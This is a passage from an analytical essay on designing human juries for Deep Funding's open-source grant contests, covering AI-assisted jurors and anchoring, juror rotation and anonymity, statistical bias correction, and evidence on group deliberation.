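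The effort of making a correction also affects how often people make one. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check supposedly AI-generated figures against tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. Half of them had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one, and this group rejected fewer. They missed more errors but also changed fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. Verdict's table of dependencies requires the same kind of effort, since a maintainer who rejects a weight has to enter another.

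Participants who liked AI missed more errors than skeptics did, and offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. A mistaken judgment of a project's importance is more like the second type of error, and a juror can't look up the right answer in a table.

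### Testing the help without giving it up

If every juror sees the AI material, nobody can tell how much it changed the verdicts. Organizers should therefore withhold it from some jurors at random and have both groups judge the same pairs.

Suppose the unaided jurors give the compiler an average multiplier of 2, the AI recommends 8, and the jurors who see the recommendation average 4. On a logarithmic scale, the recommendation has moved the average halfway to the AI's answer. One entrant forecasts 2, and another, whose model resembles the AI adviser, forecasts 8. Both are off by a factor of 2 from the aided average, so they tie. If they were scored against the unaided average instead, the first would be right and the second would be off by a factor of 4.

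This test is practical. If verdicts on a pair have a variance of 0.60, as in the running example, a doubling would be about twice its standard error with ten independent verdicts per group. Detecting a 1.4-fold shift equally clearly would take about 40 per group. More verdicts would be needed if jurors gave several each, but the current round had already collected about 200 on its main repositories by the status report.

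The organizers should score entrants on the unaided verdicts, even if they use the aided ones for other purposes. Disqualifying the model that advised the jurors isn't enough, because similar models would still benefit.

But unaided jurors may know too little. Several of Verdict's jurors felt anxious because they didn't know all 98 repositories, and some compared projects they might have skipped without the summaries. In Dong's study, one video placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI detected the error, but all 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. Scoring entrants against uninformed verdicts would reward them for reproducing errors that come from the jurors' ignorance, including any tendency to judge projects by their fame.

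*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) accepts that people who check an AI's proposals tend to rubber-stamp them, and that people who work without help are inconsistent and miss details. It proposes that experts decide what information matters and that the AI only look for it. Jurors could similarly say in advance that they want to know what depends on a project, who uses it and how hard it would be to replace. An AI could then collect those facts for every project without access to the project's rank, and maintainers could correct any errors.

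All the jurors whose verdicts are used to score the entrants would see these facts, but none would see a recommended winner or multiplier. A smaller group would see no AI material, and comparing the two groups' verdicts would show how much the facts change them. The facts are not perfectly neutral, since a figure such as a market share may distract jurors from benefits that are harder to count, but jurors can at least argue about which facts to include.

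After a juror answers, the app can show the recommendation and its reasons and let the juror revise. The organizers would score the entrants against the first answer. The revised answer could help establish the juror's considered judgment, particularly if the juror can name a fact that changed their mind. The organizers could also include a few deliberately wrong recommendations, and disclose them afterward, to help distinguish learning from anchoring. Jurors who move as far toward the wrong recommendations as toward the good ones are being anchored.

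Even then, the measured improvement depends on the standard used. With the AI's help, the average error of Dong's raters fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on a five-point scale. But the researcher who set the right answers had read the AI's comments. Measured against standards built only from the raters' unaided scores, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 instead of 0.14. Nobody rated the videos a second time without the AI, so some of the remaining gain may have come from taking another look. A funder who wants to know whether AI help improves verdicts needs a control group that gets a second look without the AI, and a panel that reaches its considered judgments without seeing the AI's recommendations.

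## How to select, conceal and rotate jurors

Jurors still have personal leanings when the questions are better. For example, a compiler builder may be enthusiastic about compilers. Organizers can make those leanings less useful to entrants by regularly replacing jurors. An entrant who spent the last round working out how much one juror likes compilers gains little if that juror doesn't serve again. Rotation also spreads the verdicts over more people, which makes the average verdict more accurate even if no entrant is studying the jurors.

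### More jurors or more verdicts

Let k jurors each give m verdicts on the same kind of comparison, such as compilers against wallet libraries. Each juror has a constant personal offset from the pool's average, and each verdict adds fresh noise. The offsets average out over k jurors and the noise over all km verdicts, so the variance of the average verdict is

σ_juror²/k + σ_noise²/(km)

The running example's variances of 0.35 and 0.25 give these results for 60 verdicts:

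| Jurors | Verdicts from each | Variance of the average | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 0.092 | a factor of 1.35 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.022 | a factor of 1.16 |
| 60 | 1 | 0.010 | a factor of 1.11 |

Asking the same four jurors for more verdicts barely reduces the variance. Even with unlimited verdicts from each, it would be 0.088, slightly higher than with seven jurors who answered once each. Neither more verdicts nor more jurors would change the shared bias, which multiplies the average verdict by 1.5 in every row.

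The formula assumes that jurors share the work equally, but a keen volunteer may give far more verdicts than the others. If one of ten jurors gives 33 of the 60 verdicts and the other nine give 3 each, the variance is 0.118, worse than with four jurors who share the work equally. Capping everyone at 3 verdicts lowers the variance to 0.043, even though it discards half the data. Averaging each juror's verdicts first, and then averaging across jurors, does equally well without discarding anything. A cap doesn't limit how extreme a juror's answers are, though. The most influential juror in the 2025 trial changed the weights by a third with only 17 comparisons.

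Rotation makes it harder for funders to compare one round with the next. If 20 new jurors replace the previous 20, the average verdict on the compiler will typically move by a factor of about 1.2 even if the software hasn't changed. If the same 20 serve twice, the typical change is a factor of about 1.1, because each juror's tendency to score high or low cancels out. A funder can keep some old jurors to track changes over time and use only new ones to score the entrants.

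### Keeping entrants from knowing the jury

Yeung and colleagues suggest two precautions, hiding the jurors' names and choosing the jurors late. Choosing late is safer because nobody can leak the name of a juror who has not been chosen yet.

Hidden names can leak. In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview, a peer-review platform for academic conferences, exposed the names of anonymous reviewers. ICLR (2025), a major AI conference, reported that somebody had collected and circulated the details of more than ten thousand papers, 45% of its submissions. Outsiders then harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organizers froze the discussions and restored the reviews to an earlier state. They also gave every paper a new area chair, the person who weighs the reviews, so that nobody would know whom to influence. They kept the same reviewers because replacing them would have created an unreasonable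 amount of work.

A funding jury can prepare for a leak by saving each verdict with a timestamp and keeping a few jurors in reserve. It can also shorten the period in which a leak matters. Contest organizers, for example, can close entries, draw the jurors and collect the verdicts within a few weeks.

A market should likewise close before the judging starts. The GG24 round collects verdicts while its market is open, and anyone with an ENS name, a readable name for an Ethereum address, can submit them. A trader could join the jury and favor projects whose tokens they hold. A juror could also trade on verdicts that nobody else has seen. The review committee accepts only verdicts with strong reasons, but a trader can also supply those when favoring their own projects.

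A rule against traders serving as jurors is hard to enforce if jurors can hide who they are. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (Shah, Bok and colleagues, 2025) describes 94 fake reviewer profiles that OpenReview's staff uncovered. Dishonest researchers had signed up under other scientists' names and tried to get assigned to review their own papers. Checking email addresses didn't stop them, because all 94 profiles had working addresses, 92 of them from reputable universities. Shah and colleagues recommend linking reviewers to their earlier publications, having known researchers vouch for newcomers, and looking closely at profiles created just before a deadline. A funder could similarly ask jurors to log in with a GitHub account that shows years of work. But every check may drive some jurors away, and logging in with an ENS name was already among the most common complaints about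 the Verdict app.

Any random selection should happen before the jurors do their work. From 2002, the International Skating Union (ISU) had figure skating judges score every performance, then dropped some judges' scores at random, for example 3 out of 12. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?*, cites a case from the 2006 world championships in which the random dropping swapped the silver and bronze medals. With the running example's variances, dropping 3 of 12 verdicts raises the variance of the average from 0.050 to 0.067. Drawing 9 jurors from 12 candidates at the start would produce the same variance and save three people the work of judging.

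### Secrecy and accountability

Gasquez argues that jurors should be public so that they have a reputation to protect. An anonymous juror can favor a friend's project without personal consequences, and outsiders have no way to notice. Gasquez also points out that nothing guarantees a secret pool is diverse.

After vote-trading scandals at the 1998 and 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union (ISU) stopped disclosing which judge gave which score in figure skating. It hoped this would let judges who had promised votes break those promises without being caught. Zitzewitz measured how much skaters gained from having a judge from their own country on the panel, including any extra points from the other judges, which could reflect vote trading. This advantage grew by about 20% after the change, but the increase wasn't statistically significant, and the ISU had enlarged the panels at the same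 time. Secrecy doesn't appear to have reduced favoritism, but the evidence that it increased favoritism is weak.

The ISU resumed publishing judges' names with their scores before the 2016–17 season, according to *home country preference analysis* (2018). BuzzFeed News (2018) found that judges still favored skaters from their own country, giving them an extra 3.4 points across 17 competitions and 3.9 points at the 2018 Olympics. These figures aren't comparable with Zitzewitz's, so we can't tell from them whether naming the judges reduced favoritism.

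A funding jury needs to hide who is serving until the entrants have their scores. Figure skating did nearly the opposite, showing everyone who was on the panel but permanently hiding who gave each score. Once entrants have their scores, the funding jury's organizers can publish the verdicts with the jurors' names. Entrants could use that record to learn each juror's leanings, so those jurors shouldn't score entrants again for at least a few rounds.

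Even if jurors are named only after the verdict, knowing they will be named can influence their decisions. A developer may hesitate to rate a project poorly if its maintainers will read the verdict and may be future colleagues. Zitzewitz describes a similar debate in university departments, where open votes might restrain personal biases but might also lead junior faculty to copy senior faculty.

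A compromise is to publish who served and where they work, but not how each juror voted. Zitzewitz could measure favoritism in the anonymous years because the judges' countries were still known. Outsiders could likewise check whether projects do better when one of their own people is on the jury, though with 20 jurors a round they would need data from several rounds.

One of Gasquez's ideas is to base jurors' reputations on how close they come to the final result, but he warns that this favors average opinions. A juror who wanted a high rating would try to guess what the others think, like the readers in Keynes's newspaper competition. Organizers would do better to rate jurors on the quality of their reasons and on whether they give the same answer when asked again.

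### Jurors from different backgrounds

Replacing one core developer with another won't reveal a bias that core developers share, so you still need a second pool of jurors. Suppose that core developers overrate the compiler by a factor of 1.5 and application developers rate it correctly. A jury split equally between the two would overrate it by a factor of about 1.2. With 20 jurors from each pool and 3 relevant verdicts from each juror, the gap between the pools' average ratings would be about twice its standard error.

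Yeung and colleagues suggest giving priority to scores on which specialists and generalists agree. This rule could strengthen a shared bias toward famous projects, because agreement would be easiest to reach on them. Almost everyone in Ethereum knows Solidity, but generalists may know little about a cryptographic library such as blst.

Disagreement between pools is more useful as a reason to investigate. Gasquez goes further by proposing that developers, funders and users each keep their own set of weights. The funding organization would choose among the sets or combine them, so it would have to say openly whose priorities it was following.

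### Correcting for individual jurors

If the organizers can't balance the jury, they can try to correct the verdicts statistically. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula as a reward model to turn a difference in scores into the probability of a choice. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes a version in which each juror u also has a scale γᵤ. The probability that the juror prefers item i to item j is

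1 / (1 + e^−γᵤ(sᵢ − sⱼ))

If item i's score is 1 higher than the other item's, a juror with a scale of 2 chooses item i 88% of the time, and a juror with a scale of 0.2 chooses it 55% of the time. The second juror's choices are nearly random, so they have little influence on the model's scores.

A juror's scale doesn't capture a preference for compilers. The model for testing whether a juror's identity helps had a separate term for that preference, but the organizers had to decide in advance that compilers might divide the jurors. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) instead estimates from the verdicts which items divide the jurors and how far each juror leans. The organizers can use the panel's consensus scores to set the weights and inspect the jurors' leanings separately.

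With only ten verdicts from each juror, noise could easily look like a leaning. A hierarchical model reduces this risk by estimating how much jurors vary and pulling each juror's estimate toward the average, more strongly when there is little data. In the running example, a juror whose single verdict is 0.9 above the pool's average gets an estimated leaning of about 0.5. If 12 verdicts average 0.9 above, the estimate is 0.85. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) used a hierarchical Bradley–Terry model on clinicians' judgments to limit overfitting while preserving the differences between clinicians, and Gasquez suggests a hierarchical model for Deep Funding.

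The model can estimate a leaning only by comparing jurors who judged overlapping sets of projects. If only compiler enthusiasts judge compilers, it can't separate their enthusiasm from the compilers' merits. The consensus scores also contain any bias that the whole panel shares.

A more serious danger is that the model will treat a minority's values as errors. Suppose 16 jurors say that a compiler matters 4 times as much as a wallet library, and 4 security specialists say the reverse. Averaging all 20 log-ratios makes the compiler 2.3 times as important. A model that measures reliability by agreement with the consensus might give each specialist a quarter of the usual influence, which raises the figure to 3.4. This improves the result if the specialists were careless, but it discounts the most valuable opinions if they were the only jurors who had thought about stolen funds.

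*NUTMEG* (2025) criticizes existing models of annotators' competence for treating consensus as correct, and proposes a model that allows for genuine disagreement between groups. Under that model, a security specialist who disagreed with application builders would not automatically count as unreliable. But the approach needs enough jurors in each group, and four specialists are probably too few.

Jurors' written reasons can help distinguish carelessness from differences in values. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined online posts that annotators had labeled as hateful, offensive or neither. The annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their choice. These highlights overlapped about as much when two annotators chose different labels (0.59) as when they agreed (0.57). Careless reading therefore doesn't explain the disagreement well, although the data couldn't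 show whether the disagreement came from the annotators' backgrounds or from individual interpretation. Similarly, two jurors who cite the same facts about a wallet library but choose different winners are probably weighing those facts differently.

One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* used a cruder correction, giving less weight to jurors whose answers had high variance because some had used multipliers as extreme as 999. A reviewer in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* had objected to similar reasoning in the earlier contest. A juror who thinks that A is far better than B, and B slightly better than C, gives varied multipliers without being inconsistent. A juror is inconsistent if they choose A over B on one day and B over A on another. Organizers can check for this by repeating questions, and should reduce jurors' influence for contradicting their own answers,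 not for disagreeing with everyone else.

### When jurors are scarce

All of these measures work better with more jurors, and Deep Funding has struggled to find them. Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation publicized Verdict's launch in December 2025. After about three months, the app had roughly 50 logins and 20 jurors had finished, according to *Lessons from Building Verdict*. The trial had attracted about 45 jurors, but over a longer period and from a list of community members whom the organizers contacted personally. Personal messages also brought in most of the new data. People who know the organizers may have similar backgrounds, so rotating among them could leave a shared bias in place.

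Nearly all the verdicts on dependencies came from sessions in which the program's leader, Devansh Mehta, sat with maintainers and talked them through the task. He is also one of the three committee members who decide which verdicts count. The other two come from the Dev Tools Guild, which has repositories in the round. In *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, the organizers call the committee a stopgap and acknowledge that it has significant power. They could publish both the accepted and rejected verdicts so that anyone could refit the weights and see how much the committee's choices changed them.

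Niemerg concluded that the main obstacle was motivation, not the app. He proposed that each of the 98 repositories supply at least one person to complete the evaluation before the repository can receive money. At ten comparisons each, this would produce 980 verdicts, compared with about 200 at the time of the status report. It would also bring in people who know the software well.

Those people would also have a stake in the result. Zitzewitz (2014) reports in *How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* that the international ski jumping federation tends to pick the least biased judges for the Olympics, while national figure skating federations, which have an interest in the result, tend to pick the most biased. Projects could instead each nominate several people and let the organizers choose.

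The organizers should also keep jurors from judging their own projects, which Niemerg's proposal would allow. Only about 2% of random pairs would include a given juror's project, so the rule would exclude very few verdicts. Maintainers could still supply facts to the other jurors. However, a maintainer might underrate a rival, and a juror who only wants to unlock a grant may rush. Compulsory service also conflicts with Gasquez's aim that projects shouldn't have to take part in the process to get funded. An important library with one overworked maintainer could lose its money. Gasquez suggests rewarding maintainers for their comparisons, which would avoid this problem as long as the reward doesn't depend on agreeing with other jurors.

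Organizers could also ask each juror fewer questions and spread the work across more jurors. In the trial, the median comparison of core projects took about 2.8 minutes (*deepfunding jury analysis*), so ten take roughly half an hour. If all 50 people who logged in to Verdict had answered four questions each, they would have given as many answers as 20 people answering ten. If a juror's leaning affects every comparison they make, the variance those leanings add to the average would have been less than half as large with 50 jurors as with 20.

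A funder with only 20 willing jurors can't replace them every round, but can still assign comparisons to them at random after entries close, so entrants can't predict who will judge what. Verdict weakens this protection by letting jurors choose some of the repositories they judge.

The funder can also require entrants to submit working models instead of lists. The organizers could then retrain each model without one juror's verdicts, score it on those verdicts, and repeat this for all 20 jurors, so that each score measures how well the model predicts a juror it hasn't seen. The GG24 organizers already want entrants to submit bots so that later rounds can reuse them.

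New jurors are most useful for choosing between the leading entrants. Gasquez suggests settling the market on a few well-tested pairs, and the organizers could choose the pairs on which the leaders disagree most. Suppose one entrant forecasts that the compiler matters 2 times as much as the wallet library, another forecasts 6 times, and one of them matches the pool's average exactly. Six new jurors who answer once each would identify that entrant about 96% of the time. If the forecasts were 2 and 3, they would do so only about 74% of the time. In that case, the funder could average the two entrants' weights instead of declaring a winner.

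## Whether to have jurors deliberate

Replacing jurors can't remove a bias that their replacements share, such as overrating famous projects. Discussion might help, because one juror may know something relevant that the others don't. A juror who rates a popular wallet far above a cryptographic library might reconsider after another juror explains how many other projects rely on the library. That would bring the verdict closer to considered judgment, which requires good information and enough time. But jurors can also talk one another into a mistake, and experiments have found that discussion can improve or worsen judgments.

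### When discussion helps

*Framing and Deliberation* (Druckman and Nelson, 2003) tested whether conversation weakens framing effects. Participants read an article about campaign finance reform that emphasized either free speech or the influence of special interests. The emphasis affected the opinions of people who didn't discuss the article and people who discussed it only with others who had read the same version. The effect disappeared in groups that included readers of both versions.

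Talking therefore seems to help when people bring different perspectives. Jurors who have all read the same AI-written summaries resemble the groups in which everyone read one version. Organizers could give jurors different summaries, or put core developers and application builders on the same panel.

Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, is a more elaborate form of discussion. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing materials, talks in small moderated groups and questions experts. Everyone then answers the questionnaire again in private, so the group never has to agree. In 2019, more than 500 American voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues this way. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) found large shifts that brought the parties'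 supporters closer together on policy, compared with a control group that didn't take part.

The control group makes it unlikely that that week's news caused the shifts. But participants also received briefings, heard from experts and spent time together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. Nor is convergence evidence of accuracy, since two groups can come to agree on a wrong answer.

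### When groups make bias worse

*Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000) found that deliberation raised mock juries' punitive damage awards and made them even more erratic than the jurors' individual awards. The researchers attribute this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more than arguments for a lower one. The wider research project, described in Harvard Law School's *Punitive Damages*, involved more than 600 mock juries and more than 8,000 citizens.

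Some of this may be specific to dollars, which gave the jurors no shared reference point. When jurors instead rated the severity of punishment on a scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones. That is also a bad sign for multipliers, because discussion that pushed answers toward the extremes would make jurors exaggerate more.

Whether a group amplifies its members' bias depends largely on how it settles disagreements. *Bias in Judgment* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996) calculates the effects of different rules for settling them. The table applies three of these rules to invented groups of five jurors who must choose between an overrated project and a better one.

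| Individuals who choose the overrated project | Groups that choose it if the majority wins | If each side with a supporter has an equal chance | If anyone who sees the right answer persuades the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 68% | 53% | 8% |
| 70% | 84% | 58% | 17% |
| 90% | 99% | 80% | 59% |

Majority rule has the most experimental support, especially for questions with no clear way to show that an answer is right. Kerr and colleagues suggest that the equal-chance rule may apply when people don't care much about their answers or badly want to preserve harmony. A single juror can persuade the others only if they recognize the right answer when they hear it, as they might in a simple mathematics problem.

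Comparing two software projects raises questions of both fact and value. A juror can show the others that a program would stop working without a certain library, but can't prove that security matters more than ease of use. Discussion is therefore more likely to help jurors establish facts than agree on a multiplier.

On a typical pair of core Ethereum projects, about three jurors in four seem to choose the pool's favorite. Groups of five jurors that followed their majority would choose it about 90% of the time. Their verdicts would look much more consistent, but the groups would choose the pool's favorite just as reliably when the pool is wrong as when it is right.

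The studies that Kerr and colleagues reviewed had mixed results. Two found that framing a choice as a gain or a loss influenced groups more than individuals, and another found the opposite. Most experiments with mock juries found that deliberation strengthened the effect of facts that jurors should ignore. In one, a defendant's unattractive appearance raised the conviction rate by 12 percentage points among individual jurors and by 18 points among four-person juries.

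An experiment by Kaplan and Miller seemed to show that deliberation made jurors less biased, because it weakened the effect of an obnoxious lawyer. Kerr and colleagues instead attribute the result to the evidence in those trials, which was so strong or so weak that nearly all the jurors already leaned the same way, leaving little room for groups to differ. Suppose a misleading description raises the share of individuals who choose the overrated project from 90% to 98%. Under majority rule, groups of five would choose it more than 99% of the time with or without the misleading description. They would be less sensitive to the description than individuals, but also more likely to be wrong.

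More recent evidence also counts against relying on groups. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (2022) reports three large experiments on biases in foreign policy, such as taking bigger risks to avoid a loss. Groups were just as susceptible as individuals, whether or not they had a hierarchy. In the Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), coauthor Carly Wayne says the work challenges the idea of groups "as a panacea for improving decision-making."

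A funding jury can avoid the pressure to follow the majority by copying deliberative polls. After the discussion, each juror privately enters a multiplier, and the organizers average the log-ratios, so a minority of two in five jurors keeps two-fifths of the influence. Jurors should also write down what they know about each project before they talk, because information that only one juror has is less likely to come up in discussion than information they all have.

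### Longer thinking without discussion

Jurors who discuss a question also spend more time on it, and the extra time alone might explain any improvement. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) studied people who judged news headlines without discussing them. Participants first answered under time pressure while holding something else in memory, then reconsidered without those constraints. Thinking longer reduced their belief in false headlines but not in true ones. This is evidence against the theory that people mainly use extra thought to defend their politics, although a multiplier may not be true or false in the way a headline is.

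The designers of Deep Funding's trial disagreed about how long jurors should spend on each pair, suggesting anything from 5 or 10 seconds to 5 or 10 minutes. Daniel Kronovet's *deepfunding jury analysis* found that jurors spent a median of 1.3 minutes on general software dependencies, less than half as long as on core projects. It found little evidence that longer thinking produced better decisions.

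His timings are too rough to settle the question because they include time spent typing reasons or away from the keyboard. Slower verdicts on the general dependencies had slightly larger multipliers overall, but when two jurors judged the same pair, the slower juror usually gave the smaller multiplier. Neither pattern shows which verdicts were better.

People also spend longer on harder questions. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) examined 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans about whom a self-driving car should spare, and related response time to the difficulty of the dilemma. If slow verdicts come mostly from close comparisons, jurors will disagree more on them even if the extra time helped. A fair test would randomly give some jurors one minute and others ten to judge the same pairs.

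Deep Funding's live sessions, in which Mehta guided maintainers through the task, are more encouraging, but they changed several things at once. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, Niemerg says the sessions produced the highest-quality data. One maintainer argued that a dependency deserved much more weight because of upcoming work on the Ethereum protocol that the AI didn't know about. A juror can explain this kind of information to others, and a model trained on old verdicts would miss it.

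The maintainers also had better lists of dependencies than jurors in the trial, and the app had already filled in an AI's weights. Niemerg had no independent standard for quality, so the sessions may simply have produced more complete and better-explained answers. The sessions were also conversations with a guide, not debates between jurors. A guide who has views about the software can influence the answers without meaning to, and using the same guide in every session would give the verdicts a new shared bias.

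### Many quick verdicts and a few deliberated ones

Few funders could pay for jurors to discuss every comparison, but organizers can collect quick verdicts on many pairs and have panels deliberate on a random sample of them. If discussion brings jurors close to their considered judgment, the average difference between the quick and deliberated verdicts on the sampled pairs estimates the bias that the quick verdicts share.

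For comparison k, let qₖ be the average log-ratio from quick verdicts and dₖ the average after deliberation. With n comparisons in both sets, the estimate is

shared bias = (1/n) Σ (qₖ − dₖ)

The organizers have to decide which project to put first in each ratio, because reversing a ratio reverses the sign of the difference. If they choose at random, a bias toward famous projects will cancel out in the average. To measure that bias, they should put the more famous project first every time. They should not put the winner of the quick vote first, because chance helps decide which project wins, and the quick verdicts would look exaggerated even if the jurors had no bias.

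Here is an invented example with four comparisons:

| More famous project compared with the other | Quick multiplier | Deliberated multiplier | Quick divided by deliberated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler and wallet library | 2.25 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Popular wallet and date package | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ethereum client and testing tool | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Web framework and cryptographic library | 1.8 | 0.8 | 2.25 |

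The average difference in log-ratios is 0.405, so quick verdicts overrate the more famous project by a factor of 1.5. In the last row, deliberation reverses the order of the two projects.

Four comparisons are far too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% confidence interval for the factor runs from about 0.9 to 2.5, so there might be no bias. With 20 comparisons and the same spread, it would run from about 1.3 to 1.75.

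Suppose one entrant predicts the quick verdicts perfectly, while a rival suspects that jurors overrate fame and divides each of those multipliers by 1.5.

| Entrant | Mean squared error against quick verdicts | Against deliberated verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the quick verdicts | 0 | 0.25 |
| Divides them by 1.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

The rival loses on the quick verdicts but wins on the deliberated ones. Organizers should therefore use the deliberated verdicts for the final ranking and tell entrants so in advance. They can release the quick verdicts for training, along with a few deliberated examples to show entrants how the two differ. They should choose the pairs for the final ranking after entries close.

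A small set of deliberated pairs can be enough to choose between two such entrants. Suppose quick verdicts overrate the more famous project by a factor of 1.5 on every pair. One entrant copies this bias, and the other forecasts the considered judgment. Suppose also that fresh panels judge 20 pairs, and their results differ from considered judgment only by chance. If each panel's result varies as much as one juror's verdict in the running example, the unbiased entrant wins about 88% of the time. If the five panelists' errors average out as independent errors would, it wins more than 99% of the time.

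The design works only if deliberation removes more than half of the shared bias, measured on the logarithmic scale. If it removes exactly half, the panel's answer is about 1.8, which is equally far from the considered multiplier of 1.5 and the quick multiplier of 2.25, so the two entrants tie. If it removes less, the entrant who copies the bias still wins. A severity shift would be worse, because the organizers would reward entrants for predicting a new error.

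To find out what discussion adds, the organizers can give another group of jurors the same facts and the same amount of time, but have them work alone. If both groups change their answers equally, the discussion is unnecessary. If only the panels that deliberate change their answers, their written reasons may show whether they learned a fact or followed a confident speaker. Each panelist should also give a quick verdict before the discussion begins. Comparing it with the same person's later verdict removes stable personal leanings from the estimate of what changed.

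Twenty 15-minute discussions among five jurors each would take 25 hours of jurors' time. At the trial's median of 2.8 minutes per verdict on core projects, jurors could give about 540 quick verdicts in that time, nearly as many as the whole trial collected. A funder short of jurors could start with the pairs on which the leading entrants disagree most, but those pairs would no longer give a fair estimate of the average bias.

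### Predicting slow judgments from quick ones

A single correction can be wrong for some projects. In the example, dividing every quick multiplier by 1.5 would lower the client's from 4 to about 2.7, even though the jurors still supported 4 after discussing it. A model might instead learn which quick verdicts to trust and which to change.

*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2018) tried this with about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. In one task, people estimated which of two quantities was larger, such as the weight of a blue whale in kilograms or 50,000. In the other, they judged whether a politician's statement was true, using online research. On the first task, they gave a probability after 15 seconds, then could revise it over the next minute and again over three more. They had longer for the political statements.

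The researchers hid most of the slow judgments from their models to imitate a funder who can afford only a few. This table shows the mean squared error in predicting slow judgments that the models hadn't seen:

| Prediction method | Comparing quantities | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with all the slow training judgments | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| The same regression with about 3% of them | 0.114 | 0.127 |
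| Always predicting 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Predicting the correct answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.242 |

With only 3% of the slow judgments, the regression kept about 60% of its advantage on the first task, and about 70% on the second, over always predicting 50%. This is weak evidence for a two-stage jury, because the advantage was small to begin with, especially for the political statements, and people's quick and slow judgments were too similar to make this a demanding test. The slow judgments were significantly more accurate than the quick ones, but by less than the researchers had hoped.

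The bottom row shows how scoring by human judgment can penalize a model for giving correct answers. A model that gave every correct answer with full confidence did worse than one that always predicted 50%. People were nearly certain about many easy questions, but they stayed close to 50% on hard ones and sometimes leaned toward the wrong answer. Squared error heavily penalizes a fully confident prediction in those cases. Softening the correct answers to match people's usual confidence reduced the error to about 0.11 on both tasks. Slow judgments are a better target than quick ones, but entrants are still scored on how well they predict people's judgments.

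The regression used other people's judgments of the same question and ignored the question's wording, so it couldn't have made predictions for a question nobody had answered. More sophisticated models did no better. The dataset contained fewer than 2,500 questions for each task, and the researchers couldn't distinguish most differences between people from noise. Evans and colleagues recommend tasks that reward more thought and answers that contain more information than a probability. Funding comparisons with multipliers might meet both conditions, but a few dozen deliberated verdicts would still be very little data. The researchers also asked volunteers how useful machine-learning papers were for their own research, which is closer to a funding jury's question, but couldn't collect enough answers.

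The project was part of a larger plan for AI alignment. Evans's slides, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, describe an AI agent that takes the action people would most approve of after slow judgment. A project page with the same title, from Ought, the organization that worked with Evans, connects this to distillation, in which a fast model learns to predict the results of a slower and better process. Ought has since discontinued the app that collected the judgments. Language models have improved enormously since 2018, so a model might now make much better use of each project's description. It would still need to learn from verdicts reached by panels whose deliberation was worth copying.

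### Asking jurors to predict one another

A cheaper correction asks each juror two questions, which project matters more and what share of the other jurors will choose it. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, propose choosing the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted. If vₐ is the share of jurors who choose project A, and sₐ is the average prediction of that share, the rule is

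choose A if vₐ > sₐ

Otherwise the rule chooses B, even if a large majority voted for A. Suppose jurors know that a famous wallet would get 90% of the votes if it mattered more than a cryptographic library, and 60% if it mattered less. They don't know which is true, so their predictions fall between 60% and 90%. The library actually matters more, and the wallet gets 60%. Jurors who chose the wallet predicted 85% on average and those who chose the library predicted 74%, for an overall average of about 80%. The wallet got a smaller share than predicted, so the rule chooses the library, even though only 40% of jurors voted for it.

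The method works here because the library's supporters know something many others have missed, and know that others have missed it. Prelec and colleagues tested it on questions with known answers, including state capitals and medical diagnoses, and found it made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

If everyone overrates fame and nobody has noticed, the votes will match the predictions and the method won't reveal the bias. A juror can also manipulate the method by predicting an unrealistically low share for a favorite project. And the method picks a winner without measuring how much more the winner matters. Organizers could instead ask jurors to predict the average multiplier, then move the actual average away from the prediction. If jurors average 2.25 but expect others to average 2.7, moving the average down by the same distance again on a logarithmic scale gives about 1.9. How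 far to move it depends on how much information the jurors have in common, which the organizers would have to guess.

Questions of value create a more basic problem. Suppose that 70% of jurors prefer the wallet because they care most about ease of use, while 30% prefer the library because they care most about security. If everyone expected only 20% to choose the library, the rule selects the library. But the result shows only that security has more supporters than people expected. It gives no reason to think the other 70% would change their minds on reflection. The method is therefore better suited to factual questions, such as which project would cause more damage if it failed. Even there, a surprising result could be a reason for jurors to discuss the question instead of a reason to overrule the majority automatically.

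### AI mediators

If discussions are expensive, an AI system could run some of them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested a Google DeepMind system with more than 5,000 people in the UK. Members of a small group each write an opinion about a political question. A language model drafts several statements for the group, and another model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings to select a statement, then revises it after the members criticize it.

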